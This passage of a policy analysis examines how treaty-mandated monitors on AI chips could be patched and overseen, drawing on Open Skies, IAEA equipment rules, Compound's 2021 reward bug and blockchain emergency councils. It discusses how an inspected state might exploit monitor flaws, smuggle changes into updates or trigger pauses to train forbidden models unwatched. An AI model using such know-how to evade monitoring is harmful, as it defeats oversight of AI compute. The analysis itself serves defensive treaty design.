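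An owner had to give 90 days' notice before changing its sensors, and any new sensor had to pass certification before use. Even if the 60-day notice for the examination fell within those 90 days, the owner would wait about three months. Neither the article on sensors nor Annex D provides a faster route for urgent changes.

A security patch would fall under the slower rule, unlike the repair of a broken camera. The repair needs no new decision because it returns the camera to the condition the states approved. A patch fixes a flaw in the approved firmware itself, so restoring the approved version would restore the flaw, and the states have to judge the patched version as something new.

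Refusing approval was also safer under Open Skies than it is for a firmware patch. An uncertified aircraft stayed on the ground, and members could use another state's certified aircraft in the meantime. When a state refuses to approve a patch, the flawed monitors keep running. To be as safe, a treaty would have to bar the use of a flawed monitor's readings as evidence and require substitute monitoring to be ready.

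### How the IAEA authorizes its equipment

The IAEA's cameras, seals and radiation detectors often sit in nuclear facilities run by the people being monitored. Each new piece of equipment goes through a long approval process, described in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre.

Member states pay for and carry out some of the development of IAEA safeguards equipment through support programmes. Engineers test prototypes in working facilities, and then an independent reviewer from a different state's support programme looks for vulnerabilities. The IAEA checks the equipment's performance, data security, reliability and documentation before deciding whether to authorize it. Authorization often takes several years.

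States therefore supply much of the expertise, while the IAEA makes the decision. Separating developers from reviewers would suit emergency patches well. If engineers from state C wrote a fix, a standing team from a rival state could attack it first, giving the other approvers at least one report from a team with a motive to find problems.

The long approval process also creates a security risk. Haddal and colleagues warn that equipment may lack the protections it will need five to ten years later. If states spend years approving a monitor's first firmware, it could be out of date by the time it enters service, and they would soon need the patching procedure.

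### Equipment shared with the inspected side

Sometimes the IAEA shares equipment with a plant's operator or with the state's own nuclear authorities. Sharing saves money and reduces workers' exposure to radiation, but it gives the inspected side more knowledge of the equipment and more opportunities to interfere. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), by Tolk of Sandia and Zendel of the IAEA, sets out the extra conditions for sharing.

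The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each sharing arrangement. Experts also carry out another vulnerability analysis of the system, set up as the two sides will use it. The equipment stays inside a sealed enclosure, which the other side can open only when someone from the IAEA is there. The sensor's data must carry cryptographic proof of which sensor produced it and when, and that nobody has changed it since. If the equipment can't meet all these conditions, the two sides must agree on other measures to make up for the weakness.

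Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary with the resources of a state. It knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and can probably get a copy to practise on. It may also know of unpublished vulnerabilities in the operating system.

Operators often find these restrictions frustrating and ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that, in many cases, trusting operators as they ask would let them alter the equipment or its data. An inspected state under an AI treaty would probably make the same complaint when it had to wait for foreign technicians to repair a monitoring device in its own data centre.

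### Patches for equipment already in service

Tolk and Zendel state that the IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch for shared equipment. An outside government therefore can't delay approval by withholding a signature, and the operator can't accept a patch and then put off installing it.

The IAEA still has to send someone to the site. Haddal and colleagues report that it typically tests unattended systems for 90 days before deploying them, because they run that long between inspectors' visits. If a patch had to wait for the next scheduled visit, the flaw could remain unpatched for up to 90 days after the fix was ready. An extra visit would shorten the wait if the state let the technicians in promptly. The repair also needs care. Tolk and Zendel warn that an operator who can see the equipment's data will know when it fails and may take advantage of the gap in monitoring.

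Neither document explains what the IAEA does when someone finds a flaw in equipment already in the field. They give no deadline for a patch and no faster route for an urgent one, and they don't say whether inspectors stop relying on the affected equipment in the meantime. Tolk and Zendel's rule dates from 2009 and covers shared equipment, so it doesn't show how the IAEA handles patches today.

Haddal and colleagues recommend a new vulnerability review after any modification, before the equipment is used. This is sensible for planned upgrades, since a change could introduce a new weakness. But requiring it for every urgent patch could leave a known flaw open while reviewers search for unknown ones. A better compromise would be a short review of the changed code before installation, followed by a full review within a few weeks.

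### One decision-maker or several

A central body can decide quickly because it doesn't have to wait for several governments, but its review has to be much better than theirs. Under the earlier invented figures, a single approver no better than an ordinary government would pass fewer genuine fixes and more smuggled changes than five-of-seven approval would. Each government in the example catches half of hidden changes. A full-time office that finished 95% of its reviews on time would need to catch about nine in ten to keep a smuggled change's chance of approval at the same 10%.

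A specialist office might manage this because it would already know the code and, unlike a busy ministry, would have little else to do. But an attacker who bribed its staff or stole its signing key could get a harmful update approved without any other government's signature.

The larger obstacle is political. The IAEA can decide alone because states have accepted its authority in their safeguards agreements. The standard agreement that Tolk and Zendel cite is for states that have given up nuclear weapons, so the strongest military powers never had to accept it for their own arsenals. Under Open Skies, the United States and Russia let foreign experts approve aircraft that would photograph their military bases, but each kept the right to refuse. Major powers negotiating an AI treaty would probably start from the same position, each wanting a veto.

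Governments might still delegate a narrower decision to a joint technical office, which could confirm that a fix corrects the reported flaw and does nothing else. The office's signature could reduce the number of governments that had to sign. Governments would keep their vetoes over new rules, new features and the list of approvers. The office would need reviewers from rival states, and any reviewer should be able to send a suspicious patch back to the full group of approvers, with written reasons.

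## Compound, 2021: a known flaw during a seven-day approval process

The cryptocurrency lender Compound provides a measured case of a known flaw waiting for approval, which neither Open Skies nor the IAEA does. Compound runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. People deposit cryptocurrency to earn interest or to borrow against it, and published programs called contracts move the money without a bank. Its developer, Compound Labs, gave up the power to change those contracts, so by 2021 only a vote by holders of a token called COMP could change them.

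### Two days of review, three of voting, two of waiting

Anyone with the backing of at least 25,000 COMP could propose a change, according to Compound's documentation. Token holders had two days to review it and then three days to vote, with one vote per token. A change passed if it won a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. It then spent two days in a timelock, an enforced delay before an approved change takes effect.

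Compound Labs wanted the delay to prevent anyone from pushing malicious code through quickly, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021). Tally, a company that runs a website for such votes, points out that the delay also lets users who dislike an approved change withdraw before it takes effect.

Compound's only emergency tool was an account called the Pause Guardian. The group of community members who controlled it could stop deposits, borrowing, transfers and the forced sale of borrowers' collateral. They couldn't stop Compound from paying out COMP, which users received as a reward for lending and borrowing.

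### From 29 September to 3 October

Proposal 62, which took effect on 29 September 2021, was meant to let voters set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. From about 22:20 UTC, it also let some users claim COMP they hadn't earned, according to *Overcompensated*, Rekt's anonymous account of the incident. Rekt credits Kurt Barry with tracing the error to two places where the code had ">" instead of ">=" and so mishandled a case in which two numbers were equal.

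Users claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, within about three and a half hours, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). A single transaction took about 91,000 of these for a $155 fee, according to CoinDesk's *DeFi Money Market Compound Overpays Millions in COMP Rewards in Possible Exploit* (2021). The faulty contract still held 112,000 COMP. Most other COMP for rewards was in a separate reserve, so Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, or about $80 million. He also said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days.

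Compound Labs removed the option to claim COMP from its website. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), a study of organizations run by token votes, notes that users could still send claims directly to the contract. Within hours of the discovery, a developer known as Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would temporarily stop all COMP rewards. But the contract was emptying much faster than the vote could proceed, and Rekt soon put the amount left at about $250,000.

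Leshner's worst case was too low, because anyone could call a public function that moved more COMP from the reserve into the faulty contract. Some developers realized this within days. One of them, known as banteg, later wrote that the plan "was to keep shush and hope nobody discovers it for a week".

The secret lasted until the morning of Sunday 3 October, when a call to the function added about 200,000 COMP, worth $66 million, to the contract. Five claims then took 66,696 COMP, worth about $22 million, according to CoinDesk's *$22M Drained From Compound Contract That Was Hit for $80M Last Week* (2021). Users kept calling the function while the fix was still days away.

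### Why the first fix never took effect

Proposal 63 won its vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October. Compound (2021) explained why in its newsletter of 14 October. Other services built on Compound collected COMP automatically during their customers' ordinary transactions, and if Compound had refused those claims, the entire transactions would have failed.

Some voters had opposed the proposal on the same grounds. A committee at Index Coop, an organization that held voting rights in Compound, opposed it by three votes to one, with one abstention. In Lavi's *COMP-63 & COMP-64*, a member explained that the proposal's side effects were unknown and that users had already taken most of the COMP. The second argument was reasonable while the contract was nearly empty, but was undermined when more tokens arrived on 3 October.

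Tyler Loewen, who had written the faulty code, proposed a better fix in Proposal 64. It corrected the bug without making claims fail, and users who had stayed out of the six affected markets continued to receive rewards. It passed on 7 October by 1,037,107 votes to none. Compound dates its execution to 8 October and Blockworks to Saturday 9 October, possibly because of time zones. Proposal 65, which would restore normal rewards in all markets, was still open for voting on 14 October.

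The exposure window therefore lasted nine or ten days instead of seven. Proposal 63 would have taken effect around 7 October, so cancelling it delayed the fix by only a day or two. The delay would have been a full week longer if Loewen had waited for the cancellation before submitting Proposal 64. A treaty should let engineers submit a second fix while approvers are still reviewing the first.

Arr00 could cancel the proposal alone because Compound let authors withdraw a change at any time before it took effect, even after voters had approved it. That was useful in this case, but in a treaty the same rule would let the state that wrote a fix veto it, so withdrawal should need the consent of other approvers.

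### Reconciling the loss figures

Published figures for the incident range from $50 million to $160 million, mainly because they count different tokens. Compound's newsletter lists the number of tokens that users returned, kept and never claimed. The first two add up to the number claimed, and all three add up to the number exposed.

| Tokens | COMP | Value at $300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed in the faulty contract | 493,000 | $148 million |
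| Never claimed | 130,000 | $39 million |
| Claimed | 363,000 | $109 million |
| Claimed and returned | 163,000 | $49 million |
| Claimed and kept | about 200,000 | $60 million |

Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform's Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* (2021) gives a figure close to the value of all the exposed tokens at the 3 October price of about $330. Blockworks' figure of over $100 million fits the value of the tokens claimed. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) puts the loss at $50 million, which matches The Block's count from the first night.

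The best estimate of the final loss is about 200,000 COMP, or $60 million. Depositors lost no money. The loss fell on COMP holders, whose tokens became a smaller share of those in circulation.

The returns were voluntary. Leshner first threatened to tell the US tax authorities about people who kept the tokens. He dropped the threat after many users objected, and Tally thinks his friendlier requests helped bring tokens back.

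### What a faster vote would have saved

The seven-day process allowed further losses from a flaw that everyone could see. Users had taken almost all of the first 280,000 COMP before 3 October, so they must have taken roughly 83,000 of the 363,000 claimed tokens after the contract received more. If approval had taken three days, a workable fix submitted on the first night would have been in place by then and prevented those claims.

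But they made up less than a quarter of the total. About 168,000 tokens had been paid out within the first three and a half hours, before any vote could reasonably have finished. To prevent this, someone would have needed the power to stop the payments almost immediately, as emergency bodies in some other blockchain protocols could.

This is a strong argument for a treaty to let states stop relying on a suspect device within hours, while the approvers take a week to examine the patch. That would be harder with a device that also enforces limits on AI chips, because turning off its controls could lift those limits, and shutting down the chips instead could close a data centre.

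### How the flaw passed review

Proposal 62 had gone through the same seven-day process as its repair and passed by 729,781 votes to none. In the text that voters saw, *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, Loewen credited several people with help and named Compound Labs among the reviewers. He also wrote that the changes had run for nearly a month on a test network and were working as expected.

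The unanimous vote is weak evidence of how many voters had checked the code. Proposal 61, which hired a firm to manage financial risks and took effect two days earlier, attracted about twice as many votes. Because votes count tokens rather than people, a few large holders could account for the difference. But many holders probably relied on the same few reviewers, as allied governments might when they sign a patch.

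Compound made a similar mistake in August 2022. Proposal 117 replaced the source of Compound's price data, but an error in the new code froze the market for ether, Ethereum's currency. Three teams had audited the code, according to CoinDesk's *Market for Compound Ether Token ‘Frozen’ After Code Bug Kills Price Feed* (2022), and BeInCrypto reports that no one voted against the proposal. The fix was only to restore the previous price source, but it took another seven days.

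Rekt's *Compound Errors* adds that the latest audit report was dated 1 April and that the code changed again 26 days later. A treaty could require auditors to sign the hash of the finished file, so that any later change would invalidate their signatures.

Returning to the previous version would be harder on a monitoring device, because rollback protection would reject the old version. Engineers would have to reissue the old code under a new version number, and the approvers would have to sign it. They could sign this fallback in advance, with each routine update. The fallback would be useful only if the update itself had introduced the fault.

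### Compound's defence and its reforms

Leshner told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Blockworks, that the incident didn't call into question whether services like Compound could operate safely. He called it "a wake-up call" for community-run protocols to improve how they introduce changes.

Tally was less sure, arguing that long delays hamper recovery from a disaster. It said shorter delays might make sense while a few holders still controlled most of the votes, because a hostile takeover would be less likely. It also suggested a fast track with a much shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. In a treaty, the higher threshold would make fixes easier to block.

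A vote in July 2024 showed that hostile proposals were a real danger. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) classifies the proposal, which would move 499,000 COMP to an outside contract, as malicious. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636 despite public warnings from members. Addresses linked to a holder known as Humpy had accumulated 682,181 COMP over the preceding months, 10 fewer than the votes in favour. Humpy had borrowed 118,089 of those COMP from Compound itself.

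A shorter process would have given opponents less time to organize. But warnings and several days of debate didn't defeat the proposal, so a delay helps only if people who spot a harmful change can still stop it or protect themselves. Under a treaty, a state that found a smuggled change during a timelock would need a way to suspend the update while others examined its evidence.

Compound kept the long approval process and spent money on better reviews. In December 2021, its voters hired the security firm OpenZeppelin for $1 million a quarter, according to Dale's *Compound DAO Uses Public Bidding Process To Hire Security Auditor*. Until then, proposers usually had to arrange their own audits. Webber (2022), writing for OpenZeppelin, reports 12 audits in the first year, along with automated monitoring of Compound's markets and votes. But according to Rekt, OpenZeppelin was also one of the three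 firms that had audited the code behind the 2022 freeze.

After the freeze, OpenZeppelin (2022) recommended that Compound require a simulation of every upgrade, look for ways to reverse upgrades instantly, and strengthen the Pause Guardian. OpenZeppelin's *Compound Case Study* describes how the people who control that account later practised responding to simulated incidents. It reports no loss of funds since 2021, though OpenZeppelin is describing the results of its own work. Changes to settings such as borrowing limits still had to wait seven days. In February 2026, Compound (2026) still listed 6.5 days for a proposal to go through governance.

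### Differences from a treaty

Compound's voters mostly wanted the same outcome, because the flaw reduced the value of every holder's COMP. They disagreed about the side effects of Proposal 63, then approved Proposal 64 with no votes against it. An inspected state might instead want to keep the flaw. Compound's process also had fixed deadlines, and holders who didn't vote couldn't delay a change that had enough support. Seven days is therefore an optimistic estimate for states that have to negotiate.

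Compound's fix was also much easier to install. Proposal 64 changed the contract for every user at once when it took effect, whereas technicians might need weeks to reach every monitor.

Compound's code was public, so anyone could study the flaw and exploit it. States might show monitoring firmware only to the approvers' engineers, which would reduce the number of potential attackers but also the number of people who could notice mistakes. The approvers would still include the governments with the strongest reasons to exploit a flaw.

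The blockchain recorded every claim, so the losses can be counted closely. A monitor that had reported false readings for nine days might leave no record of what the chips had really done. Compound's users also returned nearly half of the tokens they had claimed, which wouldn't be possible with secrets that a state had already read.

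## Emergency councils in blockchain protocols: powers granted in advance

Compound's voters took seven days to approve a fix, and nobody could stop the payments in the meantime. Many other blockchain protocols have an emergency council, a small body authorized in advance to take specified urgent actions without the normal approval process. Councils also use k-of-n approval, but the key holders are people and firms who have agreed to be on call at night.

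### Pausing, restricting and replacing

A council may have the power to pause a function, restrict particular accounts or modules, or replace code. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) classify such powers by how much of a system they affect and who can use them.

A pause stops a function for everyone. At the lending protocol Aave, for example, appointed guardians can pause one market or the whole protocol. The council can reverse a pause, but a malicious council could still do harm by stopping something that works.

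A restriction affects fewer people but is easier to get wrong. After a theft from the Flow network in December 2025, Flow's governance council restricted 1,060 accounts, fewer than 0.01% of the total, and destroyed the counterfeit tokens they held. A month earlier, the operators of the Sonic network had frozen a thief's accounts within two hours, but the thief still got 78.5% of the money out. The freeze blocked direct transfers, so the thief signed permissions that let an unfrozen account collect the funds. A treaty body that restricted one suspect monitor would likewise have to consider every other way its readings or its flaw could matter.

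The power to replace code includes the other two, because new code can pause or restrict anything. It is also the only one that could be used to install a smuggled change. Arbitrum's council has this power and has used it recently.

### The Arbitrum Security Council

The Arbitrum network processes transactions separately from Ethereum and then settles them there. Holders of its ARB token vote on changes as members of the ArbitrumDAO, a decentralized autonomous organization. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, they also elect a 12-member Security Council in two groups of six.

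Candidates need support from at least 0.1% of eligible tokens to reach the final ballot, and the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, checks them for legal compliance. Most are security specialists. The group elected in September 2025 includes the bug-bounty company Immunefi and the risk-analysis firm Gauntlet, according to *31st GRC Call* (2025). The security auditor Certora won a seat in the next election, according to *March 2026 Security Council Election* (2026).

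In August 2026 token holders extended members' terms from one year to two, starting with the group elected that March, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*. Supporters hoped to reduce fatigue among voters and candidates, who faced an election every six months. They dropped a plan to let sitting members skip the first round, as *[Constitutional] AIP* explains. The next election is due in March 2027.

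A change to Arbitrum's code can take one of three routes.

| Route | Who approves | Time before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency action | 9 of 12 Council members | No delay |
| Ordinary Council action | 9 of 12 Council members | About 18 days |
| Full vote | Token holders | At least 42 days, starting with an informal poll |

Ordinary Council actions used to need seven signatures and now need nine, according to ChainSecurity, which audited the code for the change. Emergency actions also need nine, but they skip the 18 days in which users who object could withdraw their money.

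Arbitrum's constitution allows emergency actions only in a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability in one of Arbitrum's networks, but the council members themselves judge whether an emergency exists. Afterwards, they must publish a full report on what they did and why.

The council has 12 members and needs nine to approve an action, so any four can block it. The constitution therefore advises against electing more than three members from the same organization. Nine members can remove a colleague. Token holders can also remove a member if at least 10% of eligible tokens are voted and five-sixths of the votes favour removal.

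### Four emergencies in twelve months

On 13 October 2025 the Foundation told the Council about a bug that could have left computers on the network with conflicting versions of its state. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) gives the timeline. The Foundation sent the first message at 12:23 New York time and called a meeting at 12:45, which 11 of the 12 members were able to join. Engineers sent them the proposed change at 13:48, and it took effect at 14:30, a little over two hours after the first message. The change altered a single number in a settings file, and members checked it themselves without an outside audit.

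The earlier approval model gives much better results when 11 of 12 members are available. Suppose each member has an 11-in-12 chance of reviewing a change in time, and half of those reviewers would miss a hidden alteration. A genuine fix would then pass 99% of the time and a change with a hidden alteration 4% of the time, compared with 85% and 10% for five of seven busy governments. A single successful afternoon is weak evidence for the 11-in-12 figure, but people who have agreed to be on call should respond more reliably than ministries.

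The best-known use of the power came in April 2026. On 18 April, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp, a cryptocurrency investment service, and some of the money ended up on Arbitrum. The Council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the thieves' reach. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the Council replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a message in someone else's name. It used this version to transfer the ether as if the thief had ordered it, and then restored the original contract, all in one step.

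According to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026), nine members voted in favour, exactly the number required. One of them, Griff Green, described long debates over technical, practical, ethical and political questions. The Council had information from law enforcement about the thief's identity. Members took about two days and spent part of that time deciding whether to use the power at all. Approvers facing an urgent firmware fix would have to make similar judgments.

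In May the Foundation reported a flaw that would have let anyone stop Arbitrum from carrying out approved votes. The Council blocked the one dangerous instruction about 66 hours later, according to its report, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Signing and executing the change took 40 minutes, and preparation and review took the rest. The Council had this much time because any attack would first have waited in a seven-day queue, where members could have cancelled it.

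On 1 October the Council used the milder power to pause. It stopped developers from activating new programs for Stylus, one of Arbitrum's programming systems, because AI tools had made attacks through such programs more sophisticated. Existing programs kept running, as Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action* reports.

### How fast and how well emergency powers work

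Elem and Talmon collected 705 cryptocurrency losses from 2016 to 2026. They set aside 10 economic collapses and 94 other cases, such as phishing, in which no emergency power could have helped. The remaining 601 attacks caused $9.6 billion in losses, and someone used an emergency power in 130 of them. For 52 incidents, Elem and Talmon could verify the timing, the outcome and who had acted.

| Who acted | Incidents | Median time to contain | Average success |
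|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body, such as a council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Full vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The times in the table are measured from the first credible alert, not from the start of the attack. The 2022 theft from the Ronin network went unnoticed for six days. A state that discovered a flaw in a treaty monitor would try to keep it secret, so detection could take far longer than any of the times in the table.

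Arbitrum's Council was slower than the typical delegated body in all three cases with known timings. None of the three involved an ongoing theft from Arbitrum itself, so members had less reason to hurry.

The 87.8% for full votes is an average over five cases, most of which concern recovering money after someone else had contained the damage, so it doesn't show that voting is the best way to stop an attack. When thieves stole $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, for instance, the operators of the Sui network froze $162 million of it, and a vote then authorized its return. Elem and Talmon count this as a 73% success for voting. Another of the five, a vote to adopt a hard fork (a rule change incompatible with older software) on the Gnosis network, took about 30 days and also followed an earlier freeze.

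The gap between key holders and delegated bodies is also uncertain, since it rests on nine council cases. Key holders acted sooner but saved a smaller share, perhaps because they handled attacks that were nearly over. Even a 30-minute response can't stop thefts that finish within a single transaction. Protocols have begun to use automatic checks that reject a harmful transaction before it runs.

Elem and Talmon also compared narrow actions, which affect accounts or modules, with broad ones, which affect a whole protocol or network. Narrow actions had an average success of 43.5% and a median time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for broad ones. The differences are small, but narrow actions showed no sign of working worse.

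Fewer than 50 attacks account for about 80% of the losses. Elem and Talmon say that losses follow a power law, in which a few huge events dominate, although their test result (p < 0.001) would normally count against an exact fit. The concentration of losses matters more here than their exact distribution, because an emergency power may go unused for years and still be worth having for a single major attack.

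### The cost of holding an emergency power

A protocol's designers must weigh that bad day against the cost of having people around who can override the rules. Elem and Talmon add these up in a formula:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

Here m is an emergency design, such as a council, and h is a type of attack. The terms mean the following:

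- CentralizationCost(m) is the loss of trust caused by the power's existence, which the protocol bears even if nobody ever uses it.
- Pr[h] is the probability of attack h, and Σ means adding up the results for every type of attack.
- Time(m) is how long the design takes to contain an attack.
- DamageRate(h) is how much the attack costs per unit of time until then.
- BlastRate(m) is the disruption to uninvolved users when someone uses the power. Elem and Talmon count it once per use, however long a pause lasts.

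An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that drains $2 million an hour, and that using any of the powers causes $1 million of disruption.

| Design | Cost in lost trust | Time to contain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | $1 million | 30 minutes | $1.2 million |
| Council | $0.4 million | 75 minutes | $0.75 million |
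| Full vote | None | 7 days | $33.7 million |

For the council, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 × (1.25 × 2 + 1) = 0.75. This makes the council the cheapest option here, which agrees with Elem and Talmon's view that delegation is the "sweet spot". If the attack drained more than $8 million an hour, the faster key holders would be cheaper. The formula overstates the cost of the full vote because it assumes losses continue at the same rate for a week, when a real thief would probably run out of money to take.

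The cost in lost trust is the hardest number to estimate. Elem and Talmon calculate it by multiplying the protocol's market value by a discount for the design and by (1 − s), where s is public sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. They used a computer to score 271 online posts and got an average of +0.028, which would reduce the cost by less than 3%. The posts show that people reacted differently to different interventions, but not that these reactions changed a protocol's value. Elem and Talmon advise treating the costs of centralization and disruption as aids to thinking rather than as quantities anyone can measure confidently. That advice applies even more strongly to a treaty, which has no market price.

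### Balancer, November 2025: a power that had expired

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange made up of pools, which are contracts that hold several currencies and let people swap between them. On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to drain pools on nine networks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reports one security firm's same-day estimate of $128 million. Balancer later counted $94.8 million stolen, a figure that Elem and Talmon cite.

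Each affected pool had a pause window, a fixed period after launch during which someone could stop it. Balancer's developers had limited this period so that users could eventually rely on code that nobody could interfere with.

The version 6 pools were still within their pause windows. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that an automatic emergency system responded within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every version 6 pool Balancer could pause had stopped a minute later. ForkLog, citing Balancer's findings, reports that the windows on the older version 5 pools had closed, so nobody could pause them, and that they took most of the damage.

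The two groups of pools are close to a natural experiment because they shared the flaw and faced the same attackers on the same day. They weren't identical, so the lack of a pause may not explain the whole difference in losses, but it clearly left the older pools defenceless.

The developers had treated age as evidence of safety. Elem and Talmon recommend ending a pause power only after specific achievements, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct or a long period of paid bug-hunting without a serious discovery. Even those conditions may end the power too soon for treaty firmware. States would do better to keep the pause power for as long as anyone relies on the monitor, and to limit how long any one person may hold that power.

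### Stolen keys

Anyone who obtains enough of a council's keys gains its powers. In October 2024 thieves compromised the hardware wallets of people who held keys for Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, and took about $50 million. The theft began at 15:46 UTC. Radiant's council paused the protocol on all three affected networks by 17:40 and had removed the compromised key holders by 22:10. The council limited the damage from the captured keys, but only after most of it had happened.

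Arbitrum asks its Security Council members to live in different countries and time zones, and to keep their Council key on a hardware wallet used for nothing else. They must also take part in security drills, according to *Security Council Members*. Members can replace their own keys, but the replacement waits 18 days so that the Council can veto a suspicious one. That is a long delay if a key has been stolen, although a thief with one key would still need eight more.

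Another safeguard is to give a council less power. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers readable names for cryptocurrency accounts, has a council that can cancel a proposal but can't start or amend one, according to ENS DAO's *security council*. ENS DAO acknowledges that someone who gained control of the whole council could still cancel every proposal, including any proposal to abolish the council, but after two years anyone can remove the council's power.

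The kind of expiry that left Balancer's pools undefended is ENS's last defence against a captured council. Both choices are reasonable, because a council that can block everything needs an end date more than one that can only pause a faulty pool.

Hardware wallets would not protect treaty keys from a government that orders its own citizens to sign. The council should therefore count signatures by state or bloc, even if individual members appear independent. It should also require more signatures to replace code than to pause a function, because a misused pause does less lasting harm.

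### Invented emergencies

A council can also misuse its power when none of its keys have been compromised, by declaring an emergency that doesn't exist or doesn't qualify. The Kelp theft was real, but it wasn't a vulnerability in Arbitrum, which is the constitution's example of an emergency. Members decided that it qualified anyway. Several people who welcomed the result on Arbitrum's forum pointed out that the Council had shown it could act in anyone's name, and that there were no published criteria for when it might do so again.

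Arbitrum holds its Council accountable after it acts. The Council reported what it had done and let token holders decide what to do with the money. In May they voted to release it for the victims, with 90.96% in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then a US court had restricted the transfer because people with unpaid judgments against North Korea, which some investigators blamed for the theft, were claiming the money. The Council had stopped the thief but had also unintentionally made the money available for others to claim. By early December, token holders were voting on a similar release of funds frozen after a hack of the exchange Binance, and CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote had reached quorum.

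Kinkelin, Niedermayer and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-party authorization and conflict mediation for decentralized configuration management processes*, consider the same problem for computer networks. In their system, several reviewers must all approve a change to a device's settings. They acknowledge that this is slow, so an administrator might need to bypass the reviewers in an emergency. A malicious administrator could exploit any such override. They see no way to avoid that, but suggest logging everything the administrator does while using it.

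A log can make a false emergency harder to deny, depending on who keeps it, but it doesn't prevent one. The system built by Kinkelin and colleagues stores its records on computers belonging to several parties, so no single party can erase them. A treaty monitor could similarly include every override in its attestations, with each state keeping its own copy.

An automatic log is also more reliable than a report written later. The Council's account of the Kelp freeze dates it to 11:26 pm on 21 April, but The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same time on 20 April. The 20th must be correct, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared less than an hour into the 21st. The mistake was harmless, but a one-day error could matter a great deal in a dispute about when a monitor was off.

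Logging deters people who expect consequences. A government that already planned to leave the treaty might not care about the log, so the override itself must also be limited.

### Temporary powers that stay

Governments often find emergency powers hard to give up. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which has been renewed repeatedly since 1948, partly because other laws have come to depend on it. Arbitrum's longer terms for Council members are a much milder change, but they mean voters will judge each member half as often.

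Some protocols have moved to remove their councils' emergency powers. After the Balancer attack, the council of StakeWise, an investment service, destroyed tokens in the attacker's account and reissued them to an account controlled by StakeWise's voters, recovering $20.7 million. StakeWise then began a vote to give up that power. Arbitrum's token holders can also abolish their Council's emergency powers, though a vote takes at least 42 days.

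Elem and Talmon recommend requiring councils to be reauthorized regularly. If a council continues until it is abolished, its supporters can keep it by blocking a vote, but if it expires unless the approvers renew it, its opponents can end it the same way. In a treaty that requires unanimity, a single state could then end the council by withholding its consent, perhaps just before exploiting a flaw. Renewal by a supermajority would reduce that risk. A provisional patch likewise expires unless the approvers renew it.

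### Pausing a monitor or pausing what it monitors

These safeguards all concern who can use an emergency power. A treaty also has to account for what a pause does. When a council pauses a payment system, the thief can't take more money and honest users have to wait, but pausing a treaty monitor would leave the AI chips running with nobody watching. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would welcome the pause, and might report a flaw to get one.

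The loss from a gap in monitoring also grows with the length of the gap, since ten unwatched days allow about ten times as much forbidden computing as one. Elem and Talmon can count disruption once per use because, in their view, a three-hour pause isn't three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. For a treaty, their formula would need another term, equal to the length of the gap multiplied by the harm per day of having no monitoring.

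Suppose a patch will take 20 days. Leaving the flawed monitor on causes one unit of harm a day, because only some violators know how to exploit the flaw. Turning it off causes three units a day until inspectors arrive, because everyone knows nobody is watching.

| Response | Harm over 20 days |
|---|---|
| Leave the monitor on | 20 |
| Turn it off, with no inspectors | 60 |
| Turn it off, with inspectors after 5 days | 15 |
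| Turn off the monitor and the chips together | Little from violations, but 20 days of idle chips |

With these invented figures, a pause is worthwhile only if inspectors arrive within about six and a half days. A pause therefore helps only if the monitored activity also stops or substitute monitoring begins soon.

Turning off only the faulty feature, such as remote maintenance, can sometimes avoid the choice. This won't work if the flaw is in the readings. In that case the monitor may have been useless for some time, so turning it off loses less than it seems to, but every potential violator would then know that it is off.

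Stopping the chips is the safest response for the other states but the most expensive for the inspected one. A flexHEG device could stop them automatically, but only if the flaw hasn't affected its ability to do so. Otherwise, someone has to check on site that the power is off. A hostile council could also use the authority to stop chips to shut down a rival's data centre, so that authority needs stricter limits than the authority to turn off a faulty feature.

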